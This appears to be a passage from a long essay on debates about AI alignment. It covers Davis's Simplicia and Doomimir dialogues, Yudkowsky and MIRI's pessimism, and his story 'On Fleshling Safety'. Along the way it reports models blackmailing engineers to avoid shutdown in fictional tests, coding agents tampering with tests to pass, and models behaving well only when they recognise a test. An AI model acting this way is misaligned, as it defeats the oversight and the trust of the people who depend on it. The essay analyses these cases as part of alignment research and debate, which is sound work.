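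Later tests of models' behaviour were less reassuring. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe an earlier Anthropic study in which models from across the industry faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. So a model's readiness to say yes in one conversation is poor evidence about its conduct in another, as Wentworth had warned. One of the paper's own results is more favourable to Simplicia. After Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero. But when they trained directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test and no better on separate audits. Doomimir would recognize this as optimizing for what looks good. Together, the results suggest that the choice of training data matters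 a great deal, and that a model can score well on a test resembling its training data even when that data was poorly chosen.

### Does a language model contain an agent?

Some readers thought Simplicia had conceded too much. One was nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who also objected that the alien actress assumes a hidden agent inside GPT-4. In nostalgebraist's view, Simplicia shouldn't have agreed that "the superintelligence at the end of time" will have a utility function, because she was silently assuming it will be an agent. Coherence theorems apply to things that have preferences. A language model calculates which text is likely to come next, and its training objective doesn't require it to want anything. The models became far more intelligent from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but nostalgebraist saw no matching trend towards an inner goal-seeker and asked why anyone expected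 one to appear later.

Another commenter replied with an example in which a text gives the scrambled form of a password that its author has just invented, and asks for the original. A person could use a computer to try possibilities, or pay the author five dollars for the answer. The commenter argued that a bare language model can do neither, so it lacks an ordinary human ability, and that giving it this ability would make it more of an agent. nostalgebraist answered that a model predicting the next word has no opportunity to take such actions, and that its training doesn't reward it for making a text easier to predict.

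Both seem right, but about different things. The pretraining objective doesn't require an agent, but customers want agents, and another reader noted at the time that building them looked very profitable. Companies have since trained language models to pursue tasks over many steps, with tools and internet access. Simplicia's concession about what people will eventually build therefore looks justified.

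### How exact the goals must be

Doomimir admits that hard work on present methods might gain "a few bits" of the 100 that he thinks a survivable future requires, but says this makes no difference. He compares it to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost plays using a simple program that imitates word patterns in the surviving ones. The program would do vastly better than a random one but would still almost certainly fail.

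Simplicia asks how much it matters if the recovered play is only a plausible approximation. She suspects that their real disagreement is about how narrow a target people must hit to get a given share of the future's value.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the width of the target matters so much. Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose research supplies five of the necessary bits.

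| Bits needed | Chance before | Chance after gaining five bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8 in 10^31 | about 2.5 in 10^29 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 32 |

In both cases the chance rises by a factor of 32. If 100 bits are needed, the improvement is worthless in practice, but if only ten are needed, it would be one of the most valuable things anyone had ever done. But the calculation relies on Doomimir's assumption that blind luck must supply whatever research doesn't. Training on modular addition supplied thousands of bits at once, because the data and the network's bias towards simple functions favoured the same solution.

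Davis used the number 100 again in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, with a different model. He supposes that the correct morality is 100 bits long and that each person has a one in ten chance of being wrong about each bit. The average person gets 90 right, and the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But if people's errors are independent, the majority is right about every bit, and an AI that learned the consensus could be a better moral judge than almost anyone who contributed to it. Davis offers this as part of the case for trusting Claude's judgment over that of its makers. The argument fails for errors that most people share. A commenter on the third dialogue mentioned a possible example, the tendency to treat others badly when one has power over them, and cited the Belgian Congo.

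Davis's second worry is about strong optimization. Two standards can agree on ordinary cases and still disagree at the extremes. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person alive is not the best player. Similarly, Claude and its makers may agree about what is good in the present world, but a future Claude that searches very hard for improvements may find something it considers wonderful that its makers would think is terrible. People would then be in conflict with it, and Davis expects that they would lose. An approximate copy of human values might therefore be good enough for an AI that helps with research but far from good enough for one that redesigns the world.

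Davis promised the fourth dialogue, on whether a less ambitious target would be enough, for March 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. Posts linking back to *The Standard Analogy* run to July 2026 and include no sequel. The post on Claude's constitution, also from March 2026, hints at what a lesser target might be. In it, Davis imagines people and future Claudes working together on a more powerful AI that would be corrigible to a weighted compromise between what the two sides want. Davis calls this a "deranged pipe dream" and doesn't say how much of the future it would save.

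### When the model acts

The dialogues concern GPT-4, which mostly answered questions. Developers have since used language models as coding agents, and some of these agents have tampered with the tests meant to check their work instead of fixing the program.

This fits Davis's warning about training the wrong thing. If developers reward an agent whenever its program passes the tests, tampering with the tests can earn the same reward as honest work. The cause is easy to see in retrospect, though Doomimir would again ask whether Simplicia could have predicted it. Test tampering is much weaker evidence of deceptive alignment, since an agent can aim to pass tests without having a hidden plan for the distant future. People also survived these failures and studied them, so the failures can't settle what would happen with a system strong enough to prevent that.

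An agent that never tampers might still lack good motives. It might recognize a test and behave well because of it, like Doomimir's con man who returns the five dollars. An agent's behavior on such tests also has no bearing on orthogonality or on how many bits a survivable future requires.

### Systems that work in other ways

All of this evidence comes from language models, and the first superintelligence may be a different kind of system. Davis told Cade Metz in the August 2025 email that Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects language models to plateau and be overtaken by more powerful designs that more closely resemble the human brain. No plateau was visible by late 2026. But the argument doesn't depend on one, because a better design could overtake language models even if they keep improving, and they could help invent it.

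If Byrnes is right, Davis's strongest reason for hope may not apply to more powerful systems. A pretrained model can work out that a spill calls for a sponge because it learned from what people wrote about spills. A system that learned mainly from its own experience and rewards, as animals do, could become competent without copying how humans do things. Its designers would again face the problem that looked hopeless to Simplicia in 2009.

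In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Doomimir makes a related argument that a machine that imitates human reasoning doesn't help you align a more powerful one that works differently. If you had the language model judge the other system's plans, a strong enough planner would find plans that fool the model, just as it would with a human judge. Simplicia asks in reply whether anyone needs the more powerful system. Perhaps nobody does, but a developer who thinks it will outperform everyone else's systems still has a reason to build it.

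## How Davis judges the conduct of Yudkowsky and MIRI

Davis has criticized how Yudkowsky and MIRI argue about language models, but he has also defended Yudkowsky against a charge that seemed unfair. A reader had complained that Yudkowsky used to dismiss artificial neural networks too confidently. Davis replied that Yudkowsky was dismissing people who expected these networks to work because they resemble the brain. Someone can reject that reasoning without predicting that the networks will fail. At the time, Yudkowsky was hoping for a clean theory of intelligence that would let people build an AI with good goals. If networks succeeded without such a theory, people would have powerful AI without knowing how to give it good goals.

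In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", the 2008 post that Davis had cited, Yudkowsky wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you understand about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of lift. This is a claim about making a machine work, not about making it safe. In a good reply to Davis, someone took the post to mean that missing theory would hold back capabilities as well as alignment, and added that Yudkowsky had underrated how much engineers can learn by experiment. That seems right, since researchers built language models without any equivalent of a theory of lift. But Yudkowsky claimed only that building without theory would be hard, not that it would be impossible. He misjudged how much a theory would matter, which is a smaller mistake than predicting that neural networks would fail.

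### "We were right about everything in 2014"

Davis is harsher about pessimists who say only that their old arguments were right and that capabilities then advanced. Davis says in his own voice that they are ignoring a shocking development, but he names nobody, and the charge applies only to people who say nothing more. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir comes close to this position when he says that recent advances don't bear on the shape of the alignment problem, because learning complex behaviour from training data was never the difficulty.

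The nearest real case is a dispute from October 2023, when the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" that people at MIRI had once thought it very hard to specify which outcomes humans value, and that GPT-4 had largely done it. In an old example of Yudkowsky's, you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true because the building explodes and throws her clear. It once looked hopeless to write down everything such a wish leaves unsaid. GPT-4 can identify the explosion as something you didn't want, and developers can use judgments like this to check an AI's plans.

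Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old texts. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into what an AI prefers, which is much harder than getting them into what it can predict. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The record supports him on what MIRI expected AI to understand. In 2013, Rob Bensinger of MIRI published an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Davis has Doomimir use the phrase and say that the problem was never about a superintelligence "failing to understand human values".

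Barnett claimed that developers now have a usable way to judge outcomes, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard to get. He hadn't accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't settle whether having such a method makes the rest of the problem easier.

Davis joined the dispute with a comment to Bensinger, and later said that its good reception encouraged the dialogues. Davis didn't simply take Barnett's side, and wrote in a note to prepublication readers of the first dialogue that Simplicia understood things Barnett didn't. Davis bet that one person writing both parts could do better than the people who were then arguing, and later described being as proud of the result as disappointed that it was necessary.

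One comment in the dispute goes through the argument much as the later dialogues did. The optimist grants that nobody knows how to align an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, but says that a theory that training can't aim AI at small tasks must be wrong somewhere, since people are doing that. The pessimist might then predict that the ordinary methods will stop working once AI makes plans that people can't supervise. This is a much better position than saying that the old arguments were right, because it gives people something to watch for as AI improves.

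### What the analogies are supposed to prove

In the second dialogue, Simplicia accuses Doomimir of using analogies to rule out alignment by imitation, then retreating when she asks about existing systems. One analogy is the alien actress. In another, he says that to predict what drunk people in a bar will say, you need to know everything they know, but being drunk would only get in the way. Likewise, he says, an AI that predicts nice behaviour needn't be nice.

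Simplicia asks why this doesn't also show that a network can predict the answers to addition problems without adding. Doomimir replies that niceness, unlike addition, involves more than knowledge. Simplicia answers that people only need the AI to behave nicely, whether or not it has an inner feeling of niceness. The image generator Midjourney can do a commissioned artist's job even though it doesn't work like a human artist internally.

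Simplicia then says that GPT-4's obedience doesn't seem to be part of a scheme. Doomimir answers that he never claimed it was. He is talking about almost any sufficiently powerful AI, and says that "endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate trajectories". Simplicia asks what the analogies were for, then. If they only explain that a fluent chatbot isn't a human being, she agrees but finds the point trivial. She had thought he was ruling out a whole class of alignment methods.

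Doomimir's principle is sound in some cases. We can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster, though not on which move, because we know that the grandmaster is trying to win. With AI, the disagreement is about what the system will be trying to do, and training may affect that. Doomimir can't treat the path as a detail unless he has shown that every path built on present methods leads to bad goals. He says he is "very, very confident" that they do, citing the mistakes of human raters and the pull towards general-purpose search. Simplicia is right that the strength of these reasons depends on facts about deep learning.

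A reader who reviewed the dialogue about a year and a half later mocked how little existing models' good behaviour can count against the actress analogy. The reader joked that when half of all models act nice, Doomimir's probability that they are nice doubles from 0% to 0%.

Davis makes this second criticism only through Simplicia, so it is weaker evidence of what Davis thinks of Yudkowsky than a comment in Davis's own voice would be. The jokes at Doomimir's expense are weaker evidence still. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir asks Simplicia for an example from the research literature, dislikes the one she gives, and takes her failure "as further confirmation of my views". He calls people Earthlings and sees no point in educating the ineducable. These jokes suggest that Davis finds some pessimists condescending and closed to evidence, but we can't tell from them how far Davis thinks this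 is true of Yudkowsky.

### MIRI's public messaging

The criticism of MIRI's messaging is Davis's own and comes from the review beneath the third dialogue. Davis agrees that a newcomer is right to spend a long time on the analogy with evolution, but complains that MIRI's recent messaging "just makes the analogy and then stops there". It leaves out the differences that matter most to Davis, such as the one between evolution and deliberate breeding. Davis also thinks deep learning is more like searching for a program than evolving a little animal.

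Davis then wonders whether MIRI's approach is a rational strategy for what may now be "a propaganda outlet". Davis means "propaganda" literally, as "public communication aimed at influencing an audience and furthering an agenda". The term is still an accusation, because Davis adds that MIRI doesn't seem to care much about intellectual credibility except where it brings influence over policy. Davis suggests that Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, may have taken over the role MIRI gave up, and calls the change disappointing.

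In 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which worked on the theory of goal-directed systems. Davis was surprised and asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause in AI development, wouldn't sponsor research that people could do during the pause. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope for agent foundations in particular.

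MIRI expects everyone to die unless governments act, so it has good reason to write for people who have never heard the argument. Davis's concession about newcomers applies to much of that writing, including a book for general readers. His complaint is stronger where MIRI addresses people who already know the objections.

Davis had made a related complaint about a 2024 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences that don't care about us won't spare Earth even a little sunlight. Davis found this obvious, but wanted Yudkowsky to answer Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care a little. Yudkowsky compared them to a billionaire, whose wealth is no reason to expect him to give you money. Davis pointed out that the billionaire has given many millions to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right.

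A defender replied that the essay addressed only the step from an AI not caring about humans to killing them. Davis didn't think this excused leaving out the better argument for hope, because thousands of words against weak reasons for hope don't show that superintelligence will kill everyone if stronger reasons exist. Both have a point. An essay can address one bad argument at a time, but it shouldn't leave readers thinking it has addressed them all.

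### Is Doomimir a fair opponent?

Some readers thought Davis had also chosen too easy an opponent. The person who curated the first dialogue on LessWrong felt that both characters were partly strawmen. Another reader offered to bet that Yudkowsky and Soares would disown a line in which Doomimir, discussing a model stuck repeating itself, said that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Davis deleted the phrase and admitted that he had wrongly presented the line as a point from "List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky's well-known 2022 summary of his reasons for pessimism.

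The curator of the third dialogue, who shares Doomimir's general outlook, found the portrait of him "a bit unfair" but useful. Another reader noted that Doomimir laughs, crows and loses his temper, but doesn't explain why reinforcement learning becomes more dangerous once an AI understands its own situation. A further criticism was that Simplicia never gets to the source of Yudkowsky's confidence, which is his view that all effective reasoning follows laws. Such laws would let people know the general pattern of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its particular actions. The reader who made this criticism wanted to know how much language models count against that theory, if they are evidence against the pessimists.

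Other readers defended the portrait. The reviewer who made the joke about probabilities found Doomimir arrogant but "warm and kind", and noted that Davis had used the exact words and analogies of Yudkowsky and others. The reviewer added that John Wentworth had continued Doomimir's side of the argument in the comments, which people don't do for a strawman. Wentworth's comment became an essay, which Davis later cited, agreeing that a model's use of "I" is poor evidence that it knows it is talking about itself.

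Simplicia may be the harder character to recognize. Davis has said she isn't meant to represent anyone in particular, and the reviewer wished that a real prosaic alignment researcher would argue the case in public. On balance, Doomimir's central positions are ones Yudkowsky has taken, but Davis invented his rudeness and weaker replies, so they can't count against Yudkowsky.

### "On Fleshling Safety"

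In October 2025, Yudkowsky published his own dialogue of about 20,000 words, "On Fleshling Safety". Two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether the "fleshlings" of a distant planet, which turns out to be very much like ours, will be "korrigible". Trapaucius is sure they will be, because he thinks korrigibility is the easiest and most natural way for a mind to work. Klurl thinks far too many other outcomes are possible.

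When readers asked whom the story was for, Yudkowsky said that some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, still hadn't grasped that a dataset doesn't determine an AI's motives. He mocked them for announcing that training gives the AI a reason to have the motives they want, and that gradient descent doesn't pick a random element of the space. He had little hope of rescuing the main proponents of this view, "but maybe the people they propagandize can be rescued". Yudkowsky and Davis have both described the other side of the debate in terms of propaganda, but only Davis defined the term.

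Simplicia also makes the remark about random elements, and it is true, as the addition networks show. Klurl has a better answer than mockery. He doesn't deny that filters and selection pressures exist, but says the one Trapaucius relies on isn't strong or narrow enough to leave korrigibility as the only result. A reader called this the best wording of the disagreement so far and asked for supporting numbers. Without them, Klurl's answer supports doubt about whether training will work, but not near-certainty that it will fail.

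A commenter objected that the real optimists don't argue like Trapaucius. According to the commenter, they think Anthropic's training pointed Claude at following instructions, a pattern already present in human text, and that this will generalize well enough for their purposes. They don't think corrigibility comes naturally to minds in general. In the story, Klurl says that planets obey an exact law. The commenter replied that Newton's law of gravity is not exact but was good enough for landing on the moon. The commenter allowed that the optimists' view may be "totally delusional" but asked why it would be.

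Another critic wrote a parody in which two characters discuss which number a random machine will print. One gives silly reasons why it won't be 8,888,888,888, the other scoffs at them, and the machine prints that number. The scoffer was right that the reasons were bad but had no grounds for expecting 8,888,888,888. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Klurl mostly accuses Trapaucius of overconfidence and says several times that he can't predict exactly what they will find. This is a fair defence of Klurl, but it means his claim is more modest than the title of Yudkowsky's book.

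The story also lacks the feature Davis considers most important, because neither machine trained the fleshlings or chose what they learned from. One reader expected humans to put vastly more effort into aligning AI than Klurl and Trapaucius put into the fleshlings, but was not sure it would be enough. Another replied that humanity spends many times more on making AI capable than on aligning it.
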